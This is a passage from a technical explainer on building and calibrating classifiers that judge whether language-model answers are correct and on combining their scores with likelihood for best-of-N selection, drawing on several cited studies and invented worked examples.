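Another method is to edit one fact in a correct answer. *Removing Distributional Discrepancies in Captions Improves Image-Text Alignment* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for image captions, with the image as the question and the caption as the answer. A GPT model made two kinds of edit. Replacing one element turns "a knife is on the table" into "a spoon is on the table", which teaches the classifier to check that each thing mentioned is in the image. Swapping two elements turns "an apple is to the left of a banana" into "a banana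 is to the left of an apple". The objects are the same, so the classifier must learn to check the relation between them.

Training on replacements or swaps mainly improved performance on errors of the same kind, and training on both worked best. On Winoground, a test in which a model must match two images with two captions, the untuned model got 34.3% of the sets fully right. Training on replacements raised this to 38.5%, training on swaps to 42.3%, and training on both to 47.3%.

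Edited answers are too easy to detect when the editor keeps making the same changes. In the captions, the GPT model often changed "giraffe" to "elephant" and "airplane" to "boat", so a caption with an elephant was more likely to be wrong, whatever the image showed. Li and colleagues trained a small text classifier on the captions alone, and it distinguished original from edited captions with 75.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The edited captions were grammatical and made sense, so a grammar check would not have helped.

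They dealt with this by filtering the captions. They divided them into five parts, trained the text-only classifier on four, and applied it to the fifth. They then removed the most confidently predicted 30% of the captions it labelled correctly, and repeated this for each part. A new text-only classifier trained on the remaining captions was right only 56.4% of the time. The untuned model scored 82.6% on MagicBrush, a test based on edited images. Training the main classifier on all the data raised this only to 83.0%, while training it on the filtered data raised it to 87.3%. A random sample as small as the filtered set gave 83.1%, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement.

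A third source of wrong answers is a language model's mistakes. The developer samples several answers to each question and labels them against a reference. These errors are more like the ones the classifier will encounter in use, and they train it to separate a plausible answer from a correct one, as with candidates C and D in the planet example. The method needs a reliable way to check answers, and it produces few wrong answers when the questions are easy for the model. The classifier can also learn shortcuts from sampled errors, because wrong answers are more likely to ramble, break off, or lack a final answer.

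Wrong options written by a language model can have the same problem as edited captions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found more shortcuts in multiple-choice tests that used such options than in older tests written for people. Their method, discussed again below, is also a good way to test a classifier's training data.

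### Balancing, splitting and fine-tuning

If 90% of the training answers are right, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs 0.9 gets an average loss of only 0.33 and an accuracy of 90%. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the best constant output is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69 and an accuracy of 50%, so the classifier can improve more by using its input. Zhang and colleagues always used a balanced mixture. An alternative is to keep all the data and give the smaller class more weight in the loss.

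The next step is to divide the data into training, development and test sets, keeping all answers to the same question in one set. If a question's answers are split between the training and test sets, the classifier can recognise the question and reuse what it learned about it. Kirin reports that this mistake inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model, which built several training rows from each source item and then split the rows at random. An edited answer must also stay in the same set as its original. Data about people must be split by person. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), a paper on how LinkedIn labels the qualifications in member profiles, split the members before pairing them with qualifications.

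Write rᵢ for the label of example i, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and Cᵢ for the classifier score. The loss over N examples is the binary cross-entropy:

Loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ [ rᵢ · log Cᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) · log(1 − Cᵢ) ]

For each example, only one of the two terms is non-zero.

#### A scoring layer or the words Yes and No

There are two usual ways to get C out of a language model. One is to replace the layer that predicts the next token with a classification head, a new layer that outputs a single number. The model reads the question and answer and produces a vector h, its internal representation of the text at the last token. The head multiplies h by a learned vector w, and the sigmoid function σ turns the result into C:

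C = σ(w · h)

This adds very little to the model. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, w has 1,024 numbers.

The other way keeps the model's vocabulary and trains the model to output a verdict. Zhang and colleagues train the simplest form of their generative verifier this way, lowering −log p(Yes) on correct solutions and −log p(No) on incorrect ones. By default, they also add the loss for writing correct solutions, multiplied by a constant.

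After training, the model still gives a little probability to other tokens, such as "yes" without a capital or "The". Zhang and colleagues use p(Yes) as it stands. A common alternative considers only the two verdicts:

C = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If p(Yes) is 0.54 and p(No) is 0.06, the other tokens have a combined probability of 0.40, and C is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90. C can also be calculated from the logits, the raw scores that a model computes before converting them to probabilities. The conversion divides the exponential of each logit by the same total, which cancels in the ratio, so C = σ(z_Yes − z_No), where z is a logit. The difference z_Yes − z_No is the log-odds of the verdict.

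*From Generation to Scoring* uses this formula and computes the loss on the verdict token alone. LinkedIn's previous system put many qualifications into one prompt and generated a list of verdicts, so each verdict could depend on the others. The new system was trained with one qualification per example and needed about 45,000 labelled pairs to match the old system's agreement with reference labels, which had taken about 210,000. The paper also recommends keeping the prompt identical in training and in use, and checking that "YES" and "NO" are each a single token in the verdict position.

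Using a head instead of verdict tokens often makes little difference to accuracy. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, trained the same model both ways on data for comparing answers. On one test set, the version that generated its verdict was 82.4% accurate and the version with a head 82.2%. On another, the figures were 72.4% and 70.9%.

For very small models, the head may be better. *Punching Above Their Weight* compared using a head with training the model to output the letter of the correct option on five multiple-choice tests. At 0.6 billion parameters, the head scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher on four of the five tests. At 4 and 8 billion, none of the differences was statistically significant.

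*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a much larger gap on science answers. It tested a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on whether each answer met a given criterion, and measured macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts both classes equally. A linear head on the frozen model scored 0.835, Yes/No probabilities 0.449 and generated verdicts 0.443, but only the head had been trained for the task. Fine-tuning the model on verdicts raised generated verdicts to 0.708 and Yes/No probabilities to 0.520, while the head stayed about the same at 0.828. This comparison still slightly disadvantages the two token-based methods, because the fine-tuning examples required verdicts on a whole list of criteria and the test covered one at a time.

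Whichever method the developer chooses, the score must come from the part of the model that the training used. *Punching Above Their Weight* tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a head and found that its accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 90.8% with the head to 59.2% when the options were ranked by their likelihood under the same model. A network fine-tuned as a classifier therefore isn't necessarily a good judge model for L in a combined score.

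### A complete recipe from 2026

A judge published in November 2026 puts these steps together. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, wanted to check short answers to questions about images. They started from two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, and built a separate judge for each:

1. Take up to 2,000 questions from each of 15 public datasets. Remove any whose image is nearly identical to one in the test data.
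2. Sample 16 answers to each question from the model itself, merge the identical ones, and label each distinct answer with the dataset's own scoring rule.
3. Add one generic answer per question, such as "yes", "0" or "unanswerable", and label it by the same rule.
4. Keep at most eight answers per question, of which at most four are correct. Never insert the reference answer.
5. Train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, to answer "Is the proposed answer correct?"
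6. Keep the version of the adapter that chooses best among the answers to source questions held out from training.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki include the generic answers because they later train a model against the judge's score, and such a model might drift towards short answers that always score well. They leave out the reference answers, so all the text in both classes comes from the same source, apart from the generic answers.

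The judge's score s is the log-odds of yes against no, with the capitalised and uncapitalised forms of each word added together. The loss has two parts. The first is the cross-entropy, weighted so that right and wrong answers count equally in total. The second applies to every pair of a right and a wrong answer to the same question:

pairwise loss = log(1 + exp(s_wrong − s_right))

If the right answer has s = 2 and the wrong one has s = 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, it is 1.31. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the judge can't reduce it by learning which questions are hard. It has to separate the answers to each question, which suits best-of-N selection. The cross-entropy is still necessary because the pairwise loss doesn't make zero the cutoff between accepting and rejecting an answer.

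The eight test datasets cover image tasks such as reading charts and counting objects, and the judge was not trained on four of them. On those four, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki compared the most frequent of 32 sampled answers with the answer that scored highest on the judge's log-odds plus a term for frequency. For the Qwen model, choosing by this score raised accuracy from 65.4% to 81.3% on charts, from 91.6% to 97.8% on computer-generated scenes, from 29.1% to 34.0% on photographs taken by blind people, and from 61.0% to 62.5% on counting objects in web photographs.

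As a control, they shuffled the judge's scores. Shuffling all of them changed the average gain over the most frequent answer from +5.6 points to −18.0, and shuffling a quarter of them reduced it to 0.4. The improvement therefore depended on which answers got the high scores, not just on adding another number to the vote.

### Why training on right answers alone isn't enough

The multiple-choice experiments in *Punching Above Their Weight*, mentioned earlier, show how much accuracy a model loses when it trains only on right answers and then ranks the options by likelihood. The table gives the percentage of questions that models with 1.7 billion parameters answered correctly:

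| Test | Trained on right answers only | Trained with a head on right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 66.8 | 90.8 |
| WinoGrande (resolving what a word refers to) | 65.5 | 78.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| SciQ (science) | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 55.7 | 79.6 |

Larger models didn't close the gap. At 8 billion parameters, the figures for HellaSwag were 80.2% and 95.6%.

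The likelihood loss is spread over all the tokens of the right answer, most of which can also appear in a wrong one. Training on "The planet with the shortest day is Jupiter" makes the first seven words more probable, which raises the probability of "The planet with the shortest day is Saturn" just as much. For the classifier, the shared words appear under both labels, so it can lower its loss only by using the words that differ, here "Jupiter" and "Saturn".

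### Testing for shortcuts

A classifier that relies on shortcuts can still be highly accurate on a test set made in the same way as the training set, because both sets will contain the same shortcuts. Several quick tests can find them.

#### Hiding the question

The simplest is to train a second classifier on the answers alone. For short answers such as "Jupiter", which are right or wrong only in relation to a question, it should do no better than guessing. Chandak and colleagues applied the idea to multiple-choice tests. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to pick the correct option from the list without ever seeing the question:

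| Test | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and a language model also helped create SuperGPQA. The result on MMLU-Pro was much further above guessing than the result on MMLU, where the questions come from exams for people. Accuracy was 61% on an imitation of MMLU for which a language model wrote all the questions and options.

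The second classifier needs its own training, because prompting a model with the question removed would have missed much of the problem. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen3 model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The options-only classifiers could also compare all the options to find the odd one out, but a yes/no classifier sees one answer at a time. Its closest equivalent is the caption classifier of Li and colleagues, which was right 75.9% of the time.

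A classifier that sees only the answer can score well through real knowledge rather than a shortcut. "Mercury is the planet with the shortest day" is false whatever the question was, and a model with some knowledge of astronomy can reject it. Many TruthfulQA options are also complete statements, so part of the 83% may come from real knowledge. It helps to read the answers on which this classifier is most confident, as Li and colleagues did when they found the giraffes.

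Another test is to remove the question from a trained classifier's input and measure how much its scores change. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) did this with reward models for reasoning problems and found that removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing the reasoning steps. The models seem to have relied more on whether a solution was internally consistent than on whether it addressed the problem. However, a worked solution usually repeats the important facts of its problem, so some of the question's content was still in the input.

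#### Surface features

A second baseline uses only features that can be measured without understanding the answer, such as its length, whether it states a final answer, and whether it hit the token limit. Kirin compared such a baseline with a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, on the task of choosing one of four answers to a logic question. On the 39 test questions that had both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right answer 34 times and the baseline 35 times, against 23 expected by chance. Without the baseline, the probe's result would have looked like a success.

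This happened because, for 34 of the 39 questions, at least one of the four answers contained no readable verdict. The model had usually run out of tokens before giving one. For 26 of these questions, avoiding such answers was enough to guarantee a right choice. Kirin then sampled new answers until every question had four readable ones. Of the 32 test questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe now chose a right answer for 27 and the baseline for 24, compared with about 21 expected by chance. The difference of three questions is too small to show that the probe was better.

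A classifier can also use the difficulty of the question as a shortcut. If it has learned to recognise hard questions, it will give low scores to all the answers to them, and most of those answers will be wrong. In another of Kirin's experiments, on 599 logic questions, adding the internal activations to the surface features raised the AUROC by 0.095. When the baseline also included prompt length and the number of proof steps, the gain fell to 0.032 (95% confidence interval −0.031 to 0.098).

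Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes this shortcut, because the difficulty is the same for both. A probe given only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. This within-question figure is the relevant one for best-of-N selection.

#### Rewording right answers

If all the edited answers in the training data are wrong, a classifier can succeed by detecting edits. Rewording a correct answer without changing its meaning, for instance from "turns once in about ten hours" to "rotates once in roughly ten hours", and checking whether the score drops tests for this.

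Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, ran this test on versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. The usual benchmark asks whether the original caption scores higher than one with a damaging edit, such as "blue grass" for "brown grass". They added a harmless edit, such as "chestnut grass", and required both correct captions to score higher than the wrong one. The table shows how often the models succeeded when the edit replaced a word or phrase:

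| Model | Original caption above the wrong one | Original and reworded captions both above the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| CLIP without extra training | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| DAC-LLM, trained with edited wrong captions | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| CLIP trained by Kamath and colleagues on wrong edits | 73.9% | 55.7% |
| The same with harmless edits added | 69.0% | 58.0% |

Even a model that guesses would score lower in the second column, so some drop is inevitable. But DAC-LLM's lead over plain CLIP shrank from 26 points to 2. On average, DAC-LLM scored the harmlessly edited captions slightly lower than the wrong ones (0.131 against 0.134), while the originals scored 0.160.

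Adding harmless edits to the training data reduced the problem but slightly lowered scores on the usual benchmark. The edits have to be small. DAC-LLM had already been trained on extra correct captions, but these were freely written and didn't resemble the edited ones, so a small edit remained a reliable sign of a wrong caption. The harmless edits also have to cover the right types of change. Kamath and colleagues found that training on word replacements did little for captions with reordered phrases, and training on reordered phrases did little for captions with replaced words.

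### Testing on unfamiliar answers

The answers a classifier scores in use will differ from its training data in ways its developers didn't plan for, a problem known as distribution shift. One way to estimate its effect is to leave a whole type of wrong answer, such as swapped facts, out of training and report the AUROC on that type separately. An average over all types can hide a complete failure on one of them.

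Huang and colleagues tested four judges built by fine-tuning open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Each did well on its own developers' test set, where some matched or beat GPT-4. The judges then compared pairs of answers in which one was correct and the other was wrong but looked better, for example because it was longer or more fluent. On four sets of such pairs, they chose the correct answer between 16.5% and 46.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4, prompted without fine-tuning, chose correctly between 64.2% and 76.6% of the time.

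Those judges date from 2023, and their training labels came largely from other language models. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's results on the four excluded datasets show that a newer judge trained on sampled errors can transfer. Those datasets contained ordinary questions and mistakes, though, not answers chosen to look better than they were. Zhang and colleagues also found useful transfer to harder problems. They used grade-school maths to train a verifier that reasons before giving its verdict. When they used it to choose among solutions to competition problems, the share solved rose from 28% to 44.6%.

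The classifier should be tested separately on answers from an unfamiliar model, because models differ in style and in the mistakes they make. A clean test is to collect answers from several models, train on all but one, and compare the classifier's accuracy on the left-out model's answers with its accuracy on the others. Kirin suggests that performance may not carry over to answers from a new source. It used probes that had learned to rank answers from public datasets, in which many of the wrong answers to maths and coding questions were corrupted versions of right ones. On answers sampled from the model itself, the probes' AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.48, no better than guessing. That test covered only 16 questions, and the change from corrupted answers to real mistakes may have mattered as much as the change of source.

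Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found some evidence that training a judge on the mistakes of the model it checks can matter more than the judge's size. Their 7-billion-parameter judge, trained this way, chose better answers than a general-purpose judge with 27 billion parameters on 12 of 14 datasets. But the larger judge had learned its task only from text examples, which also put it at a disadvantage with images.

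### Calibration

Even a classifier that ranks answers well may give misleading probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give an example from grade-school maths in which Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. A model's solution applies the $10 price to the pair instead of to each service, so it counts the bundle as $8 instead of $16 and concludes that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. A conventional classifier with a scoring layer gave this solution a score of 0.999. The verifier that reasons before its verdict found the mistake and gave it 0.0015.

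This example shows that a classifier can miss a subtle error and give a wrong answer a very high score, but it can't show that the classifier's probabilities are wrong in general. If the probabilities are accurate, about one in a thousand answers with a score of 0.999 will be wrong. Finding out whether the scores are too high requires counting how many high-scoring answers are wrong.

A calibration plot compares the classifier's scores with how often the answers are right. The developer groups labelled answers by score, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each group, the plot shows the average score on the horizontal axis and the fraction of right answers on the vertical axis. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Suppose 200 answers have scores above 0.9, with an average of 0.96, and 150 of them are right. The point for this group is at (0.96, 0.75).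 With 200 answers, chance could explain a gap of about 6 percentage points but not one of 21, so the classifier is overconfident.

Neither the loss nor the readout guarantees calibrated scores. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki state that their objectives train the judge to discriminate and rank, but do not establish calibrated probabilities. *From Generation to Scoring* likewise warns that dividing by p(Yes) + p(No) only makes the probabilities of the two verdicts add up to 1 and doesn't calibrate the score.

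If the calibration plot shows that the scores are off, a simple fix is to fit two numbers, a and b, on the development set and replace C with σ(a · s + b), where s is the classifier's log-odds. A value of a between 0 and 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and b raises or lowers all scores. If a is positive, the answers stay in the same order. A calibration plot can't replace the other tests, because a classifier that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the answers are right, yet its scores can't be used to choose among them.

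#### When the share of right answers changes

Balancing the classes creates its own calibration problem. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, and gives a score of 0.9 to 450 of the right ones and 50 of the wrong ones. Of those 500 answers, 90% are right, which matches the score.

Now suppose that only 10% of answers are right in actual use, so there are 9,000 wrong answers for every 1,000 right ones. If the classifier scores right and wrong answers as before, it gives 0.9 to 450 right answers and 450 wrong ones. An answer scored 0.9 now has only an even chance of being right. The classifier still tells right from wrong just as well, but it learned p(Yes) from data in which half the answers were right.

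Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that an answer is right are the product of two factors: how much more often such an answer occurs among right answers than among wrong ones, and the overall odds of a right answer. Only the second factor has changed. Write π for the share of right answers. In log-odds, the correction removes the old share and puts in the new one:

corrected log-odds = s − log(π_train / (1 − π_train)) + log(π_use / (1 − π_use))

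After balanced training, π_train is 0.5, so the middle term is zero. In the example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by the new overall odds of 1 to 9 gives 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5. If the developer balanced the classes by weighting the loss, π_train is the weighted share, 0.5, not the share in the raw data.

Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen answers from actual use is usually enough for a rough estimate of π_use. The same labelled answers can also be used to set a threshold directly. LinkedIn's system similarly chooses its threshold on validation data to get the desired trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections, without retraining the model.

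The formula assumes that both right and wrong answers in use resemble their counterparts in training. This is reasonable if the wrong answers in training are samples from the same model on similar questions. It fails if they are mismatched pairs or edited facts, since real mistakes are likely to be harder to detect. In that case, the developer needs labelled answers from actual use to refit a and b.

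The correction adds the same amount to every answer's log-odds, so it never changes a ranking by the classifier score alone. It also leaves the ranking by the combined score unchanged if C is added to the likelihood score as log-odds. If C enters as a plain probability, the correction widens some gaps between answers and narrows others, which can change which answer ranks first.

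## Putting the two scores on one scale and adding them

The likelihood score is an average of log-probabilities and the classifier score is a probability, so their sum has no obvious meaning. One version of the sum, however, has an exact meaning, and most practical formulas depart from it.

### A sum with an exact meaning

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Let the first be that a model writes the answer y to the prompt x, and the second that y is correct. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

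log P(y | x) + log P(correct | x, y) = log P(y and correct | x)

The right-hand side is the log of the probability that the model writes exactly this answer and that the answer is correct. Three conditions have to hold:

- The first term is the total log-probability, not the average, and it includes the end-of-answer token. Without that token, it covers every answer that begins with these words.
- The first term comes from the model that wrote the answer, at the settings used for sampling. A separate judge supplies the probability that the judge itself would write y, which may be very different.
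- The classifier is calibrated. If it gives 0.9 to answers that are right only half the time, the joint probability comes out almost double what it should be.

LEVER, the code-generation system described earlier, uses this product. Ni and colleagues also give the verifier the program's result, E(y), so the full formula is

score(y) = P(y | x) · P(correct | x, y, E(y))

Showing the verifier the result doesn't change the derivation, because the program determines the result. Ni and colleagues remove duplicate samples before LEVER pools the programs that return the same result. Otherwise a program sampled five times would count five times, even though its score already includes its higher probability.

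This pooling treats a shared result as evidence that the programs producing it are correct. It worked well for Python, raising accuracy on grade-school maths from 18.3% to 22.1% with the CodeGen model. On database queries, it lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 51.0%. Ni and colleagues suggest that wrong queries often return the same trivial result, such as "0" or an empty table, so their scores are added together.

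LEVER uses the exact formula only for its two database datasets. For the two Python datasets, Ni and colleagues found that length normalisation helped, probably because Python programs vary more in length. The first factor is then exp(L), so the product is no longer the probability of any event, and the pooled scores can exceed 1.

The joint probability can also be the wrong quantity to maximise. In the earlier noble-gas example, if the model writes "helium" 100 times as often as "oganesson" and the classifier gives both the same score, helium's joint probability is 100 times as high even though both answers are equally correct. If the classifier were perfectly informed and calibrated, picking the answer with the highest classifier score would give the best chance of being right, and adding the likelihood could only lower that chance. The likelihood is worth adding because real classifiers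 make mistakes, and the likelihood may be wrong on different answers.

Ni and colleagues found some evidence of this. They ranked programs by each score, removed more and more of the lowest-ranked ones, and checked how many of the rest were correct. The verifier was generally better at removing obvious failures. Among the top-ranked programs, it did poorly on three of the four datasets, and the generation probability usually did better there. The product of the two scores did best on all four datasets. Ni and colleagues call this a test of calibration, but it only tests how well each score ranks the programs. The results therefore support combining the scores but don't show that the third condition holds.

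### The planet example

Suppose a classifier gives the four answers to "Which planet has the shortest day?" the scores in the table. All the numbers are invented. From here on, p stands for the classifier score, because C is also the name of a candidate.

| | A: Jupiter (correct) | B: Jupiter, with detail (correct) | C: Saturn (wrong) | D: Mercury (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −1.2 | −8.0 | −11.0 | −4.5 |
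| Likelihood score L | −0.60 | −0.80 | −1.10 | −0.50 |
| p | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| log p | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −1.61 |
| Log-odds of p | 1.39 | 1.73 | 2.20 | −1.39 |

The likelihood score alone picks D, and the classifier alone picks C. Both are wrong.

The exact formula picks A, with a joint probability of 0.24. But it puts D above B by a factor of almost 8, even though the classifier strongly prefers B, because B's longer wording is so improbable as a whole. This is the usual reason for switching to the average and adding a weight:

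S = (1 − α) · L + α · log p

*A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (Vassertail and Levy, 2022) used this formula to choose among machine translations. The second model was a copy of the translation model, fine-tuned to predict each translation's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. So p was a predicted BLEU score (0.473 meant 47.3 BLEU points), not the probability that a translation was correct. The formula can still be used with such a score, because the sum is already a heuristic once L is an average.

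In the example, D still ranks first when α is below about 0.07. A ranks first from there to 0.77, B from 0.77 to 0.84, and C above 0.84. A correct answer therefore ranks first for any α between about 0.07 and 0.84, even though a wrong answer ranks first on each score alone. This is because A and B do fairly well on both scores, while C and D each do badly on one.

### Probability, logarithm or log-odds

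The classifier term can be p itself, log p or the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). All three put the candidates in the same order, so the choice makes no difference if the classifier is the only score. In a sum it matters a lot:

| Classifier term | A correct answer wins for α between about | Winner at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.14 and 0.86 | A |
| log p | 0.07 and 0.84 | A |
| Log-odds | 0.03 and 0.39 | C |

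The forms differ in how much the score rises when p increases at different points on the scale. Going from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.09 to p, 2.30 to log p and 2.40 to the log-odds. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 also adds 0.09 to p and 2.40 to the log-odds, but only 0.10 to log p. With log p, a high likelihood can therefore almost never make up for a very low classifier score, while high classifier scores differ so little that the likelihood determines the choice among those answers.

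Using log p suits a classifier that is good at spotting bad answers but poor at ranking good ones, which is how LEVER's verifiers behaved on most datasets. It also limits the effect of overconfident scores. The conventional verifier mentioned earlier gave a wrong maths solution a score of 0.999, which is 6.9 in log-odds, far more than any likely difference in L, whereas log p can never exceed 0.

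Scores near 1 are common. *UniScale* (2026), a paper on dividing computing power between choosing a model and checking its answers, analysed 105,840 verifier scores. Correct answers scored 0.88 on average, and most scored close to 1. Log-odds would spread out these high scores, since 0.98 and 0.999 differ by 3.0 in log-odds but only 0.02 in log p. This helps only if the small differences carry information. The verifier's AUROC was 0.81, but that doesn't show how well it ranked answers with scores close to 1.

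Log-odds have a practical advantage when the classifier outputs a verdict token, because they equal the gap between the two logits. *OSCAR* (2026), an image-search system, converts this gap to a probability. A grader that needs log-odds should skip that step, because in 32-bit arithmetic a gap of 20 rounds to a probability of exactly 1, from which the log-odds can't be recovered.

Adding is also exact on the log-odds scale if the pieces of evidence are independent once it is known whether the answer is right. Each piece then adds the log of how much more often it occurs with right answers than with wrong ones. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, use a sum of this form to combine repeated judgements of the same answer, with less weight on uncertain ones. They call this a heuristic and not a probability, because repeated judgements may depend on one another and the criteria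 may overlap. They then multiply the scores for different criteria, and note that the result depends on how many criteria there are. For example, a score of 0.95 on every criterion gives a product of 0.86 with three criteria and 0.60 with ten.

Adding L to the log-odds is an even looser heuristic. L measures how probable the wording is, not how much more often such wording occurs in right answers than in wrong ones. Labelled data can be used to convert L to that scale, in effect by fitting a regression.

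Using p itself is reasonable when the other score also runs from 0 to 1. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which ranks search results, averages two such scores. One is an expected relevance grade from 0 to 4, divided by 4, and the other is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Taking exp(L) puts the likelihood on the same scale. In the planet example, exp(L) ranges from 0.33 for C to 0.61 for D, and A again has the highest score when exp(L) is averaged with p.

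### Standardising

At α = 0.5, the score that varies more across the candidates has more influence on the ranking. In the planet example, the classifier term, log p, has a standard deviation of 0.63 over the four candidates, about 2.7 times the 0.23 of L. With log-odds in place of log p, the ratio is 6.1, which is why C wins at α = 0.5 in that case.

The usual way to put the two scores on one scale is to standardise each by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Another is min-max scaling, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses min-max scaling in Weaver, a method for combining many imperfect verifiers. Some output unbounded scores such as log-likelihoods and others output probabilities, so without rescaling the large numbers would dominate. The paper also warns that a score of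 0.8 may mean different things for different verifiers. On the same set of answers, some verifiers gave mostly very high or very low scores while others spread theirs almost evenly, and rescaling the range doesn't remove such differences.

If the scores of the four planet answers are standardised together, A wins at α = 0.5 whether the classifier term is log p or log-odds. Standardising makes no new rankings possible, because for one set of candidates, subtracting the means doesn't change the order and dividing by the standard deviations only changes the weight. Equal weights after standardising correspond to α = 0.27 with the original log p and α = 0.14 with the original log-odds. Standardising helps by giving a particular α a similar effect whichever form the classifier term takes.

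#### Within a prompt or across prompts

The mean and standard deviation can come from the candidates for one prompt or from a large development set. Using one prompt's candidates adapts the scale to each question, but it has three drawbacks.

The scale is unstable when there are few candidates. In the standardised example with log p, removing D changes the winner from A to B, even though D finishes third. D accounts for most of the variation in log p, so without it the standard deviation of log p falls from 0.63 to 0.05, and the gaps among the other three classifier scores count for much more.

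Standardising can also magnify noise. If the classifier gives three answers nearly equal scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and p is the classifier term, standardising produces the same values as it would for 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the scores are all equal, the standard deviation is zero and the formula fails.

The most serious drawback of standardising within a prompt is that scores can no longer be compared across prompts. Suppose one question has two answers with classifier scores of 0.95 and 0.85, and another has two with 0.10 and 0.05. After standardising, the better answer to each question gets +1 and the worse one −1, so the 0.10 answer ranks above the 0.85 answer. No threshold on these scores can reject bad answers, and selecting the highest scores from a large pool would include the best answers to questions that the model got entirely wrong.

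Standardising each AI system's answers separately gives every system an average of zero, so the averages can't show which system tends to do better. They can still show this if all the systems' answers to a question are standardised together.

Fixed constants from a development set avoid these problems because they apply the same conversion to every answer. They don't remove differences between prompts already in L, such as the lower likelihoods of answers to open-ended questions. When a system has to choose an answer and then decide whether to show it, it can sensibly choose by the combined score and show the chosen answer only if its calibrated p meets a threshold.

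The same choice arises in *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which combines verifiers without any labelled answers. The method can estimate each verifier's reliability from the answers to one question or from the pooled answers to many. A single question gives less data, but a verifier's reliability may vary between questions. The method relies on agreement patterns among three verifiers at a time, so it can't set the weight between just two scores.

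### Ranks and filters

Replacing each score with its rank removes the units, so p, log p and log-odds give identical results. But it also discards the size of the gaps between scores. In the planet example, the likelihood order is D, A, B, C and the classifier order is the reverse, so every candidate's two ranks add up to 5 and all four tie.

Search engines often add reciprocal ranks (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on), which rewards a high place in either list. That makes things worse here, because C and D each get 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, while A and B each get 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83. The ranks don't show that the classifier scored D far below the other three.

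Reciprocal ranks are better suited to merging long lists that tend to agree. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) uses them to merge the results of many searches, then rescales the totals across all candidates before including a verifier's score. Other merging methods performed about equally well in its tests.

The grader can instead use the classifier as a filter, rejecting every answer with p below a threshold and ranking the rest by likelihood. With a threshold of 0.5, this removes D and picks A. Any threshold above 0.20 and up to 0.85 leads to a correct answer. At 0.88, only C is left.

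A filter is an extreme form of the weighted sum, in which the classifier term is 0 above the threshold and minus infinity below it. It makes sense when no likelihood, however high, should make up for a failure. Tomihari and Ichikawa reject new programs that don't compile or that fail any of the public tests, before comparing the remaining ones in detail. A filter is riskier when the classifier is uncertain. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a correct answer with p = 0.49 is rejected, while one with p = 0.51 gets no penalty. The grader also needs a rule for when every candidate fails.

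In LEVER's experiments, the main alternative to the product was a filter that used no classifier, but dropped programs that crashed and ranked the rest by likelihood. The product did better than this filter on all four datasets.

It is worth using some labelled data to choose the threshold. Weaver converts its verifiers' scores to yes or no before combining them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, its accuracy was 52.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 67.1% when it could use labels for 1% of the data, and 72.7% with labels for 5%. Weaver combines many verifiers, so the effect may be smaller with one well-calibrated classifier. In another test in the Weaver paper, changing how scores were converted to yes or no only modestly affected how often the combined score picked a right answer.

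### Training one model on both objectives

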